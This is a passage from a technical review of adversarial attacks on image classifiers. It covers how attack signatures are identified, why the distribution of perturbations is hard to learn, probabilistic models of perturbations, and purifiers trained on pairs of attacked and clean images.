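Different attack algorithms leave recognisable traces. Several groups have trained networks to infer some of the details a defender would need to reverse an attack, such as its rule, strength or target classifier.

*Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* (Souri, Khorramshahi et al., 2021) tested whether a network could identify which of five attacks had been used on an image, or recognise the image as clean. The attacks were PGD, two versions of CW, DeepFool (which searches for a short path across the classifier's decision boundary) and a patch attack (which changes only a small square). On CIFAR-10, the network was right 57.5% of the time when given only the image and 94.2% when also given the true perturbation.

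A defender does not have the true perturbation, so Souri and colleagues trained another network to estimate the clean image and subtracted that estimate from the attacked image. Accuracy with this estimated perturbation was again 94.2%. On Tiny ImageNet, it was 85.5%, compared with 95.7% for the true perturbation.

Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, tried to identify an attack's budget as well as its type. They used a ten-class subset of ImageNet and one target classifier. Their 17 categories were FGSM, ℓ∞ PGD, ℓ2 PGD and a random-search attack called Square, each at four budgets, plus a patch attack. To estimate a perturbation, they compressed the attacked image as a JPEG and subtracted the compressed version from it. Accuracy was 85.05% with these estimates and 99.4% with the true perturbations. The 99.4%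 is less surprising than it sounds, because the budget of an FGSM perturbation is the size of its largest value. When they added four more ℓ2 budgets close together, accuracy fell to 72.11% for the estimates but remained at 97.18% for the true perturbations.

The perturbation can also contain information about the classifier the attacker used. In *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) varied three traits of a CIFAR-10 classifier: the size of its filters, the function applied between layers and the share of weights set to zero. Each trait had three options, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The table includes their average accuracy in identifying the three traits for PGD and Square at a budget of 8/255.

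| Study and task | Options | Attacked image only | With estimated perturbation | With true perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souri and colleagues: attack, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 57.5% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Souri and colleagues: attack, Tiny ImageNet | 6 | 59.4% | 85.5% | 95.7% |
| Nicholson and Emanuele: attack and budget | 17 | 54.8% | 85.1% | 99.4% |
| Yao and colleagues: classifier traits, ℓ∞ PGD | 3 per trait | 66.6% | 83.2% | 95.1% |
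| Yao and colleagues: classifier traits, ℓ∞ Square | 3 per trait | 38.9% | 44.1% | 44.4% |

Each method computes its estimated perturbation from the attacked image, so the estimate adds no information beyond what the image contains. It still helps the network because it leaves out most of the picture, which otherwise obscures the much weaker perturbation.

An estimate can be good enough to identify the attack without being close to the true perturbation. A JPEG estimate includes real image detail lost in compression, yet it is enough to identify most attacks. Souri and colleagues trained their estimator partly to make attacks easy to recognise, which can lead a network to exaggerate an attack's signature. For DeepFool on Tiny ImageNet, their estimates gave 75.3% accuracy, compared with 64.0% for the true perturbations.

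A signature may also come from the software rather than the attack. *Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples* (2021) detected PGD from the lowest and highest values in each colour channel. A threshold on these values flagged 90% of attacked images at a budget of eight brightness levels and 97% at sixteen, and it passed 88% of clean images. But the images' pixel values ran from −1 to 1, and under very large budgets the lowest values converged on 0. The attack software had probably forced pixels towards the range from 0 to 1. If so, the threshold would miss PGD run with the correct setting.

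Yao and colleagues found that a network trained on one type of attack worked best on similar types. For example, training on ℓ∞ PGD helped with FGSM, but much less with ℓ2 attacks. Training on a mixture of attacks improved the results for every attack except Square, which uses random search instead of the classifier's gradient. Even when given the true perturbation, the network could infer little about the classifier from a Square attack.

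## Why is their distribution hard to learn?

Identifying which attack produced an image narrows down p(δ | x) but doesn't fully determine it. The defender still needs to know how probable each perturbation is for each possible clean image. This is hard to learn for several reasons, and more data and faster computers would help with only some of them.

### Everything the perturbation depends on

The notation p(δ | x) hides most of what δ depends on. An FGSM perturbation depends on the image, its correct label, the classifier's weights and the budget. PGD adds the step size, the number of steps and a random starting point. Let θ stand for the classifier, the attack and its settings. A defender who doesn't know θ needs the mixture

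p(δ | x) = Σ_θ p(θ) · p(δ | x, θ),

where p(θ) is the probability that an attacker uses θ. The defender can draw samples from p(δ | x, θ) by running the attack, whereas p(θ) describes what attackers choose to do.

Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Purification through Representation Disentanglement*, argue that this dependence makes purification different from ordinary denoising. Researchers usually assume that random noise is Gaussian, because the sum of many small independent errors is close to Gaussian. That reasoning does not apply to a perturbation, which is a function of the image, and its distribution remains unknown. Perturbations are also correlated with the image's content. A denoiser learns the structure of pictures from its training data, and if the perturbations share some of that structure, it will learn the attack's patterns too. Bai and colleagues conclude that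 a network trained only to turn attacked images into clean ones will overfit to the attacks it has seen.

Anyone with the clean image, its label and the classifier can compute the FGSM perturbation exactly, so dependence on the image does not by itself make the distribution unknown. It is unknown to the defender because the defender lacks the clean image and usually θ as well. The evidence for the correlation is thin. Bai and colleagues compare frequency spectra and find more high frequencies in perturbations, but Maiya and colleagues found that the important frequencies vary with the dataset.

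The claim about overfitting is easier to test. Bai and colleagues computed attacks against an ensemble of four ImageNet classifiers, with a budget of 16 brightness levels, and measured how often a separate classifier mislabeled the purified images. The purifiers included HGD, a denoiser whose training data contained many FGSM examples; NRP, a related denoiser trained on perturbations that distort a network's internal features; and JPEG compression, which involves no training on attacks. The attacks included TI-DIM, a multi-step attack designed to transfer to unfamiliar classifiers, and SINI-TIDIM, a later variant of it.

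| Purifier | Error under FGSM | Error under TI-DIM | Error under SINI-TIDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 31.0% | 69.5% | 61.9% |
| HGD | 4.0% | 68.2% | 16.0% |
| NRP | 11.1% | 31.5% | 18.1% |

HGD's error rises from 4.0% under FGSM to 68.2% under TI-DIM, as we would expect if it had overfit to the perturbations it was trained on. However, JPEG compression, which isn't trained on any attack, does just as badly under TI-DIM, so part of the rise comes from the strength of the attack. HGD also performs well under SINI-TIDIM, although both SINI-TIDIM and TI-DIM are newer than HGD. A defense trained on one kind of perturbation can therefore fail badly on another, but the novelty of an attack does not predict when this will happen.

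Some conditions in θ matter much less than others. Gong and colleagues ran PGD on the same images with two step sizes, with and without a random start. For their network trained on both pixels and labels, the average pixel error stayed between 8.91 and 8.97, and label agreement between 93% and 95%. The network trained only on pixels had an equally steady error, from 5.94 to 5.99, but its label agreement ranged from 40% to 61%. Small differences in the attack can evidently determine whether a perturbation remains effective after purification by a network trained only on pixels.

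The budget matters more, but a defender can vary it during training. Collaert and colleagues draw a new budget at random for each training example, so that their purifier is trained on images ranging from nearly clean to strongly perturbed.

The classifier leaves a much clearer mark on δ than on the attacked image. For CW attacks, the network that Yao and colleagues trained identified the classifier's traits 96.66% of the time from the true perturbation but only 35.42% of the time from the attacked image, little better than guessing. A defender who doesn't know which classifier the attacker used therefore lacks information that strongly affects δ and can barely be inferred from the attacked image.

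### Undoing a single step

Suppose the defender does know θ, and the attack is a single step of FGSM. Rearranging the formula for the attack gives

x = x' − ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)).

This is a fixed-point equation. The unknown x appears on both sides, so the defender needs the gradient at the clean image to find that image. The correct label y is also unknown, though on CIFAR-10 the defender could try all ten labels. If several labels gave consistent solutions, the defender would have to use the prior to choose between them.

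The equation is easy to solve for a weighted-sum classifier. For a given label, the gradient has the same signs everywhere, so the defender can compute them at x' and subtract the perturbation. That is why the defender in the 100-coordinate example only had to choose between two classes. In a deep network, the signs change from place to place, possibly within the distance of one FGSM step.

More than one clean image can then fit the same attacked image. If the attacked image is a single pixel with value x', the clean value was either x' − ε or x' + ε. The lower value is a solution if the loss rises with brightness at that value, and the higher value is a solution if the loss falls there. If the loss peaks between them, both are solutions. Such a peak is plausible near an attacked image, because the attacker moved the image to raise the loss.

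The usual way to solve a fixed-point equation is to put a guess into the right-hand side, take the result as the next guess, and repeat. Here the guesses may never converge, because the sign function jumps from −1 to +1. A pixel value can alternate between x' − ε and x' + ε forever, and each jump can change the gradient at the other pixels.

Attacking x' again in the direction of the correct label amounts to making only the first of these guesses, and uses the gradient at x' instead of the gradient at x. Suppose a fraction a of the signs match at the two points. Pixel values whose signs match return exactly to their originals, and the rest end up 2ε away. For d pixel values, the distance from the clean image becomes 2ε√((1 − a)d), compared with ε√d before the step. The step therefore brings the image closer to the original only if more than 75% of the signs match.

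The repeated PGD attack described earlier was a stronger version of this idea. Even when given the correct label, the classifier and the budget, it moved the images further from their originals at every setting Gong and colleagues tried. To check whether the second attack had found the original perturbation, they reversed the change it had made and added the result to the clean image. The classifier gave the same wrong answer as before in only 4.8% to 7.2% of cases.

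PGD is even harder to invert exactly, because each of its steps has an equation like the one above. The projection back into the budget also discards information. Once the change to a pixel has been clipped to +ε, the attacked image does not show how far past the limit the last step went.

A trained network estimates the solution to these equations from examples instead of solving them. In the same comparison, Gong and colleagues' denoiser reduced the average distance from 20.60 to 11.73. When they added its estimated perturbations to the clean images, the classifier repeated its original wrong answer 97.4% of the time. A useful approximation may still be possible, although exact inversion may be infeasible even for a simple attack.

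### Three thousand dimensions

A covariance matrix is a standard way to describe how quantities vary together. It records the variance of each quantity and the covariance of each pair. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the matrix has 3,072 × 3,073 / 2 = 4,720,128 free entries. The defender would need at least 3,073 perturbations of the same image for the estimated matrix to cover every direction. Because p(δ | x) depends on x, every image needs its own matrix, so 50,000 training images would require about 236 billion entries. The matrix for a single photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in work on ImageNet, would have 11.3 billion.

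Ignoring the covariances makes the problem much smaller. In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) described each image's perturbations with 6,144 numbers, a mean and a standard deviation for each pixel value. They chose this simple form mainly to save computation, but still called the amount needed to fit it separately to each image "prohibitive". They needed so much partly because they were training a robust classifier. The perturbations changed as the classifier did, so they had to keep refitting the distributions. A defender whose classifier is already trained would have to fit each distribution only once.

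Counting matrix entries also overstates the difficulty. Given the clean image and θ, an FGSM perturbation is fixed, so every entry of its covariance matrix is zero. In the 100-coordinate example, the attack shifts every image along the same line, so one pattern of signs describes all the variation. A neural network can also share what it learns across images instead of storing a separate matrix for each.

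High dimension makes learning p(δ | x) computationally demanding, but probably not impossible. Diffusion models can generate convincing new CIFAR-10 images, which have the same 3,072 dimensions as their perturbations. The supply of clean photographs is limited, but a defender can compute as many perturbations of each one as time allows.

### Several perturbations for one image

Many different perturbations of an image can fool the same classifier. Dong and colleagues measured how much they differ on 100 test images, using a classifier with ordinary training. Perturbations from repeated runs of PGD were, on average, a Euclidean distance of 1.56 apart. Dong and colleagues also fitted a distribution to include varied perturbations. Samples from it were 1.95 apart on average and about as effective as attacks. Repeated runs of PGD therefore find only some of the perturbations that would fool the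 classifier.

For a CIFAR-10 image and the common budget of ε = 8/255, two perturbations with every value at ±ε and unrelated signs would be about 2.46 apart. The PGD results are closer together than that, so they have a good deal in common. But their spread is still several times the average length of a CW perturbation, which was about 0.33 in the experiments of Yao and colleagues and 0.42 on the undefended network described earlier.

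A network trained on squared error learns to predict the average of the possible answers, so if it predicted δ from the clean image, it would output the average of the successful perturbations. With PGD results 1.56 apart, that average would typically be about 1.1 from any one of them and might not be a successful perturbation.

A purifier is in a better position, because its input x' contains the particular perturbation the attacker used. It averages over the clean images that could have led to x', not over every perturbation of one image. Varied perturbations still make its task harder, because when an attack can move each image to more places, more clean images can end up at the same x'. Suppose a purifier can tell only that a certain pixel value rose by ε with probability 60% and fell by ε with probability 40%. The best guess under squared error is a rise of 0.2ε. Subtracting it reduces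 the root-mean-square error only from ε to 0.98ε, so nearly all of the perturbation stays in the image.

If the network were trained on absolute error instead, its best guess would be the median of the possibilities. Here that is a full rise of ε, which is right 60% of the time and off by 2ε otherwise. Gong and colleagues used absolute error, but their network trained only on pixels still restored fewer than half of the labels in the ImageNet comparison described earlier, so averaging under squared error cannot be the whole explanation for poor recovery.

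A generative model could return several candidate images with their probabilities instead of one compromise between them. That takes more computation, and it would not help the defender choose between two equally probable candidates.

### What classifiers have in common

Adversarial perturbations often transfer, which means that a perturbation computed against one classifier also fools another. A defender may therefore not have to learn the distribution from scratch for each classifier. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) tested transfer between classifiers of the same design trained on CIFAR-10. Its attack used between one and seven classifiers to search for a single perturbation that would cause 20 images from one class to be classified as another. The perturbations could also fool classifiers that were not used in the search.

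The patterns a purifier learns can also transfer between classifiers. Gong and colleagues took PGD attacks on one classifier, estimated the perturbations with their denoiser, and tested the estimates on four other classifiers. The estimates fooled them between 77.5% and 90% of the time. The denoiser's training data included attacks on all four, which may have helped, but the estimates clearly contained patterns that affect more than one network.

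One possible reason is the shared non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) proposes another. A network may represent more features than it has room to keep separate, so changing one feature disturbs others. In small artificial networks where the overlap between features was known, PGD found perturbations close to those the theory predicted. Attacks on image classifiers also had the predicted structure. If the explanation holds for large networks, a defender could in principle predict some of the structure of δ from how a network stores its features.

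*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that the examples that transferred between two networks trained on MNIST formed a 25-dimensional space. An MNIST image has 784 pixel values, so this is a small part of the space of possible perturbations. But the paper's explanation for transfer is that the more directions there are that fool each classifier, the more likely it is that some of them fool both. Transfer may therefore depend partly on the same variety of perturbations that makes recovery ambiguous.

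*PubDef* (2023) examined 264 attacks on each image, made by running 11 algorithms against 24 classifiers. The goal was to train a classifier on a few of these attacks and have it withstand the rest, which should work if the perturbations lie close to a low-dimensional space. *PubDef* acknowledges that the method could fail otherwise. The cosine similarity between the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks was 0.17, where 1 means that perturbations point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular.

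For an image the size of CIFAR-10's, unrelated perturbations would typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so 0.17 is far too high to be chance. It is high enough for attacks to transfer but too low for recovering the clean image. If every value is +ε or −ε, a similarity of 0.17 means that 58.5% of the signs match. In the weighted-sum classifier used earlier, that would move the score about 7.5 times as far as random noise typically does. But subtracting one perturbation to remove the other would increase the pixel error by about 29%, because subtraction reduces the error only when more than 75% of the signs match.

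Perturbations also transfer unevenly between classifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that ordinary PGD perturbations transferred well only between classifiers trained on attacked images. When either classifier had ordinary training, transfer was weak and the two classifiers' sensitive directions had almost nothing in common. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) trained a network to produce perturbations against one CIFAR-10 classifier. These perturbations transferred much better to classifiers of the same design than to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

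Yao and colleagues found a direct link between how well perturbations transfer between classifiers and how hard it is to tell from δ which classifier it was made for. They compared 27 classifiers that shared a basic design. Perturbations transferred easily between classifiers that differed only in the share of weights set to zero, and the network that identified classifiers from δ often confused these classifiers with each other. It rarely confused classifiers whose perturbations transferred poorly. A defender may therefore be able to use one learned distribution for a group of similar classifiers, but would need others for less similar ones.

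### The attacker's choice

More data and computation would make it easier to learn in thousands of dimensions, allow models that keep alternative answers separate, and let the defender train on more classifiers and perturbation budgets. But they would not reveal p(θ). A defender can compute a billion more PGD perturbations and learn nothing about how often attackers use PGD, because every sample comes from an attack the defender chose to run.

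Collaert and colleagues show how a wrong guess about the perturbations can weaken a defense. They trained one purifier on CW perturbations and another on PGD perturbations, then tested both against unaware attackers. The images came from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

| Dataset | Training attack | Accuracy under CW | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CW | 94.36% | 87.33% |
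| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 91.45% | 92.23% |
| CIFAR-100 | CW | 75.51% | 28.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 66.67% | 52.90% |

On CIFAR-10, a purifier trained on one attack and tested on another loses only a few percentage points of accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the purifier trained on CW is just over half as accurate against PGD as the one trained on PGD. Collaert and colleagues suggest that PGD perturbations are larger and more spread out, so what a purifier learns from them applies more widely, while CW perturbations are smaller and more specialised.

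A purifier can also restore the label after an unfamiliar attack without having learned the attack's distribution. Gong and colleagues tested their denoiser on an attack that limits how far brightness moves between pixels instead of how much each value changes. After purification, 97.5% of the images had the same label as their clean versions. But when they added the estimated perturbations to the clean images, only 37.5% produced the original wrong label, compared with 80.43% for the kinds of attack used in training.

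Training on a wider range of attacks makes sense if attackers are unaware of the purifier. The defender does not know which attacks they will choose, but their choices do not depend on the defense, so a broad enough mixture may approximate them. An adaptive attacker chooses θ after studying the purifier. This makes p(θ) depend on the purifier, so each new purifier changes the distribution it has to reverse.

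## How has the distribution been modelled directly?

Several groups have defined a probability distribution over the perturbations of an image and fitted it numerically. Each had to choose a family of distributions that is tractable in thousands of dimensions and an objective for selecting one member of that family. The choice of objective matters more than the choice of family for recovering the clean image.

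### A Gaussian around one image

*NATTACK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) fits a separate distribution for each image. It searches for a distribution whose samples the classifier will probably get wrong, rather than for a single adversarial example. The method is designed to attack black-box classifiers, whose outputs an attacker can see but whose weights and gradients are hidden.

The model starts from a list z of independent Gaussian numbers with means μ and one shared standard deviation σ:

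x' = proj(½(tanh(z) + 1)), z ~ N(μ, σ²I).

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, so the expression in brackets always gives pixel values between 0 and 1. As in PGD, the projection then brings the image back within the budget. The result depends on the clean image through this projection and through μ, which Li and colleagues fitted separately for each image. They chose σ by trying several values.

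The fitted μ minimises the average, over samples x', of

max(0, log f_y(x') − max_{c≠y} log f_c(x')),

where f_c(x') is the probability that the classifier assigns to class c. This quantity is zero whenever the classifier is wrong.

Samples from the fitted distributions fooled six of 13 defended classifiers on every image, and five more on over 90% of images. The method's lowest success rate was 47.9%, against adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacked images.

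With the usual setting of σ = 0.1, a mid-grey pixel value has a standard deviation of about 0.05 before the projection, which is more than a budget of 8/255. If the mean is the clean value, the projection puts about 53% of samples exactly at +ε or −ε, and in this respect the model resembles PGD.

The objective used by Li and colleagues rewards only success, so it is flat once every sample succeeds. Two distributions centred on quite different perturbations can both fit perfectly, and the objective gives no way to tell which of them a real attack would produce. It therefore cannot be used to answer the question Li and colleagues end with, which is what family of distributions would model adversarial examples well.

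### A flow trained on clean images

On CIFAR-10, the samples in this model vary independently around the mean in each pixel value. The mean can hold a detailed pattern, but the random variation around it cannot. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2020), in *AdvFlow*, replaced the tanh formula with a normalising flow, a neural network G that turns Gaussian numbers into an image through steps that can all run backwards. Reversibility gives an exact formula for the density of any image x = G(z):

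p(x) = p(z) · |det(∂G/∂z)|⁻¹.

The determinant measures how much G stretches volume near z. Dolatabadi and colleagues trained G, without using any perturbations, to give clean images a high density, and then froze it. To attack an image, they sampled z ~ N(μ, σ²I) and set x' = proj(G(z)). They adjusted only μ, starting it near the point that G maps to the clean image, and used the same loss as NATTACK.

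For small changes, δ ≈ J · δ_z, where δ_z is the change in z and J is the matrix of derivatives of G at the clean image. The random part of δ therefore has covariance σ²JJᵀ. This formula gives all 4.7 million covariance entries for a CIFAR-10 image, so they don't have to be estimated from perturbations. However, J describes how natural images vary near x, and an attack's perturbations may vary differently.

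Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude that their perturbations have dependent components and that NATTACK's always have independent ones. The claim about NATTACK is correct for CIFAR-10 but not for ImageNet, where Li and colleagues, who developed NATTACK, enlarge a 32-by-32 grid of Gaussian numbers by interpolation, which makes neighbouring pixels vary together.

The flow made attacks harder to detect. Dolatabadi and colleagues trained detectors on examples of each attack and measured how often a detector ranked an attacked image as more suspicious than a clean one (guessing gives 50%). On CIFAR-10, one detector scored 97.95% against NATTACK and 66.85% against AdvFlow. It scored 99.50% against a flow with random weights, so the concealment came from training the flow on clean images. The effect was less consistent on photographs of house numbers, where one of three detectors did slightly better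 against AdvFlow than against NATTACK. Both attacks fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier on more than 99% of images.

As in the 100-coordinate example, a model of clean images gives a defender little reason to remove perturbations like these.

### Worst-case distributions for training

Dong and colleagues, whose measurements of varied perturbations appeared earlier, fitted distributions in order to train a more robust classifier. Their objective is

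min_w (1/n) Σᵢ max_{pᵢ} { E_{δ~pᵢ}[L(f_w(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)] + λH(pᵢ) }.

Here w stands for the classifier's weights, n for the number of training images, and pᵢ for a distribution over perturbations of image xᵢ within the budget. The entropy H(pᵢ) measures how spread out that distribution is, and λ sets how much the entropy counts. The inner maximisation finds a distribution with a high average loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower that loss.

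Without the entropy term, the distribution can collapse onto a single perturbation. An average never exceeds the largest value in it, so no distribution gives a higher expected loss than one that puts all its probability on the worst perturbation. The method would then be ordinary adversarial training. The entropy of a continuous distribution falls towards minus infinity as the distribution shrinks to a point, so any positive λ prevents the collapse.

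If pᵢ could be any distribution within the budget, the inner problem would have an exact solution:

p*(δ | x) = exp(L(f(x + δ), y)/λ) / Z(x, y),

where Z(x, y) makes the probabilities integrate to one. Dong and colleagues used λ = 0.01. At that value, raising the loss by 0.1 multiplies a perturbation's density by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. As λ approaches zero, the density piles up on the worst perturbation.

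They did not work with p* itself but with three families that are easier to optimise:

- **A bounded Gaussian.** The perturbation is δ = ε · tanh(u), where u is Gaussian with its own mean and standard deviation for each pixel value. Fitting these separately for each image made training about five times as slow as adversarial training with PGD.
- **A network that outputs the Gaussian's parameters.** One network takes any clean image and returns the means and standard deviations.
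- **An implicit generator.** The network takes the clean image and some random numbers and returns δ directly. It can represent more complicated distributions, but there is no formula for the probability of a given δ. Even the entropy has to be replaced by a lower bound.

On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, classifiers trained with the three families correctly labelled 50.56%, 50.04% and 49.81% of images under every attack in the test suite, compared with 48.26% for adversarial training with PGD. Dong and colleagues had tried the implicit generator because the true distribution of perturbations was unknown and a wrong formula might fit it badly, but the generator's flexibility brought no gain.

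They also used the three families to attack an undefended classifier. The Gaussian fitted to each image separately lowered accuracy to zero, but the two networks left it at 9.24% and 9.83%. Sharing one network across images takes less computation, but some images evidently need perturbations that the shared network doesn't produce.

### Densities without a fitted family

One can also write down a density like p* and sample from it without fitting anything. Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization*, replaced the fixed budget with a penalty on distance:

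p(x' | x) ∝ exp(L(f(x'), y) − (γ/2)‖x' − x‖²).

A larger γ keeps the samples closer to the clean image. Langevin dynamics draws the samples by repeatedly taking a small step towards higher density and adding fresh Gaussian noise. It needs only the gradient of the log density, so it doesn't require the constant that makes the density integrate to one. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained on such samples was 57.23% accurate under PGD at 8/255, compared with 56.8% for the adversarial training benchmark that Jagatap and colleagues cite.

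A successor, *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026), uses the same form for a different purpose. It splits the density into a "victim" factor that grows with the loss and a "distance" factor that shrinks with distance from x. With squared Euclidean distance, the distance factor is Gaussian noise around the clean image. The goal is a classifier that stays correct on as many draws of that noise as possible, so the method samples from the product but gives high-loss samples less weight in training. With enough samples per image, these weights exactly cancel the victim factor and leave training on Gaussian noise. The practical version takes one sample per image and reduces the weight of high-loss samples much less, so the cancellation is far from complete.

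One CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 80.62% of noisy images at the largest noise scale, compared with 77.03% after adversarial training with PGD. However, its accuracy under PGD attack was only 32.53%, compared with 45.80% after PGD training. Higher accuracy under one distribution of perturbations can evidently come with much lower accuracy under another.

### A mixture for evaluation

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, fitted a distribution in order to grade classifiers. Earlier work measured how often a classifier stays correct under random perturbations from a fixed distribution, usually Gaussian or uniform. In practice, the person doing the testing rarely knows which distribution is right. Wang and colleagues therefore take the lowest value over a whole set P of distributions within the budget:

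R(x, y) = inf_{p∈P} Pr_{δ~p}[the classifier labels x + δ as y].

The model is a mixture of several Gaussians. A small network can set the mixture's weights, means and covariances from the clean image, its label, both or neither. Because full covariance matrices are too large, the mixture generates perturbations on a coarser grid and enlarges them to the size of the image. A scaled tanh keeps the result within the perturbation budget. The model is trained to lower the classifier's margin, the gap between its score for the correct class and its highest score for any other.

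The table gives results for a CIFAR-10 classifier at a budget of 16/255, counting only images that it classified correctly before perturbation.

| Source of perturbations | Still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 97.21% |
| Gaussian noise | 95.28% |
| Fitted mixture, using image and label | 76.29% |
| PGD, three steps | 3.10% |
| AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks | 0.00% |

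Draws from the mixture cause far more errors than ordinary noise does, but still fool the classifier only about a quarter of the time. Wang and colleagues prove that if P included distributions concentrated on a single point, R would equal the ordinary worst-case measure. Dong and colleagues' objective collapses in the same way. The large gap between 76.29% and zero therefore reflects the limits of the mixture and how it was fitted, as well as the classifier's behaviour.

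Another comparison shows that the fitting did not find the best mixture even within the chosen family. A mixture that can use the image should cause at least as many errors as one that cannot, since it could always ignore the image. With seven components, however, the classifier stayed correct on 84.17% of draws when the mixture used only the image, and on 73.25% when it used neither image nor label. These figures contradict Wang and colleagues' claim that stronger dependence consistently gives lower values.

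### Worst case and actual attacker

All these distributions describe perturbations that would fool, or at least disrupt, a particular classifier. Recovering clean images requires a different distribution, which describes how often a real attacker sends each perturbation. The two can differ greatly even when both contain only successful perturbations.

Suppose the loss for an image has two local peaks within the budget, at 2.0 and 1.9. PGD climbs from a random starting point to whichever peak lies uphill, so if 70% of starting points lead to the lower peak, PGD produces that perturbation 70% of the time. But if the peaks have the same shape, p* with λ = 0.01 makes the higher one about 22,000 times as probable. Used as the likelihood in Bayes' rule, p* would therefore give the attacker's usual perturbation almost no probability.

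A fitted distribution can also omit effective perturbations while barely lowering the objective. Suppose it covers only half of a set of equally effective perturbations. Its average loss is the same as if it covered the whole set, and its entropy is lower by log 2, which reduces the objective by about 0.007 at λ = 0.01. The omission hardly matters for training a classifier, because the samples are still strong attacks. But a defender who used the distribution to recover clean images would assign zero probability to half of the perturbations an attacker could use from that set.

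The bounded Gaussian's density falls to zero as a pixel change approaches +ε or −ε, because tanh reaches those limits only at infinity. The model was built to cover strong perturbations within the budget, but it gives zero density to FGSM's perturbations, which lie at those limits, whichever clean image the defender considers.

Wang and colleagues say they built a tool for assessing classifiers, not a new attack. They estimate a classifier's minimum robustness when the distribution of sensor noise or other random disturbances is unknown. A pessimistic estimate is useful for that purpose. When recovering a clean image, however, assuming a pessimistic model of the attack doesn't make the estimate safer, because a wrong likelihood can favour the wrong image.

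### Turning a fitted distribution into a recovery method

Given a fitted distribution q(δ | x), a defender would still need a prior p(x) on clean images and a way to search over them. The most probable original is the x that maximises

log p(x) + log q(x' − x | x).

The candidate x appears in the prior, in the perturbation it implies, and as the image on which q depends, so each step of the search changes all three. A defender therefore needs q for every candidate the search tries, whereas an attacker needs it only for the one image they already have.

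| Model | Work for each new candidate image | Can the defender compute q for a given δ? |
|---|---|---|
| NATTACK | a new fit | yes on CIFAR-10, including values at the limits |
| AdvFlow | a new fit | not easily once the projection has changed any values |
| Bounded Gaussian, fitted per image | a new fit | yes |
| Network that outputs Gaussian parameters | one pass through the network | yes |
| Implicit generator | one pass through the network | no, only samples |
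| Densities sampled by Langevin dynamics | an integral over all perturbations | only up to Z(x, y) |
| Wang and colleagues' mixture | one pass through the network | only for patterns the coarse grid can produce |

Li and colleagues report that attacking a CIFAR-10 image takes about 30 seconds, so a search that needs a new fit for each of 1,000 candidates would take more than eight hours. Fitting most of these models also requires the correct label, which the defender would have to guess.

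Densities built directly from the loss contain less usable information than they seem to. Bayes' rule compares different clean images for a fixed x'. The loss at x' depends only on x' and the label, so it is the same for all candidates with the same label and cancels out. The density then contributes only the budget or distance penalty and the factor 1/Z(x, y). The penalty alone is the Gaussian term that Zhang, Luo and Zhang tried in the purifier described earlier, where robust accuracy dropped sharply. Everything else about how the attack depends on the clean image is in Z, which Langevin dynamics avoids computing.

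The loss does help to compare labels. The usual cross-entropy loss favours labels to which the classifier gives a low probability at x'. That is reasonable if the image was attacked, but on a clean image it would make the defender less likely to choose the correct label, so the defender would again need to know how often attacks occur.

The network that outputs Gaussian parameters comes closest to what recovery needs, because it gives a density for any candidate at little cost. It would need a different objective. Instead of maximising the classifier's loss, the defender would run the attacks they expect and choose the network's parameters φ to maximise

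Σᵢ log q_φ(δᵢ | xᵢ),

where δᵢ is the perturbation that an attack actually produced for image xᵢ. This objective heavily penalises a model that gives low probability to a perturbation in the data. The model would also need some probability exactly at ±ε, as NATTACK has, to handle FGSM and PGD.

Dolatabadi and colleagues similarly suggest, as future work, using flows to model the distributions of well-known perturbations. Li and colleagues trained a network on clean images paired with the results of their own attack, but it predicts only a starting value for μ. Fitting q to attacks this way requires a large set of clean images paired with attacked versions. The same pairs are enough to train a network that maps x' directly to an estimate of x, without a density, prior or search.

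## How well do networks trained on attacked and clean pairs recover the original?

If a network R is trained on enough pairs of attacked and clean images, with squared pixel error as the loss, its best possible output is the posterior average described earlier, even though it never computes p(δ | x). The pairs take the place of explicit models of the prior and the perturbation distribution, but only for the attacks the defender chose to run. All the attackers in this section are unaware of the purifier, and adaptive attackers do much better.

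### Small errors that grow

The simplest loss compares pixels. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) found that the small error left by a denoiser trained with it can grow as it passes through the classifier. If each of 20 layers enlarged the error by 30% relative to the image's own signal, it would end up 190 times as large. *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes the same effect in ordinary denoising autoencoders, which compress an image and rebuild it without the noise.

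Random errors do much less harm than adversarial ones of the same size. In the weighted-sum classifier, an attack moved the score about 44 times as far as random noise did. If a denoiser removed 90% of the perturbation from every pixel, the remainder would still move the score about 4.4 times as far as random noise as strong as the original attack typically does.

The high-level representation guided denoiser, or HGD, therefore compares the two images inside the classifier. Its loss is

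‖F(R(x')) − F(x)‖,

where F is the output of one of the classifier's top layers. The classifier's weights stay fixed and only the denoiser learns. An error that grows on its way through the network now raises the loss, while an error that the classifier ignores costs nothing. For the same reason, a low loss doesn't guarantee that the pixels are close to the originals.

HGD was one of the top two defences in a 2017 competition. Its designers trained it on FGSM and iterative attacks and left the search for a better set of training attacks to future work. When Bai and colleagues computed the attacks on a single classifier instead of an ensemble, HGD's error rate was still much higher under TI-DIM (35.5%) than under FGSM (3.2%).

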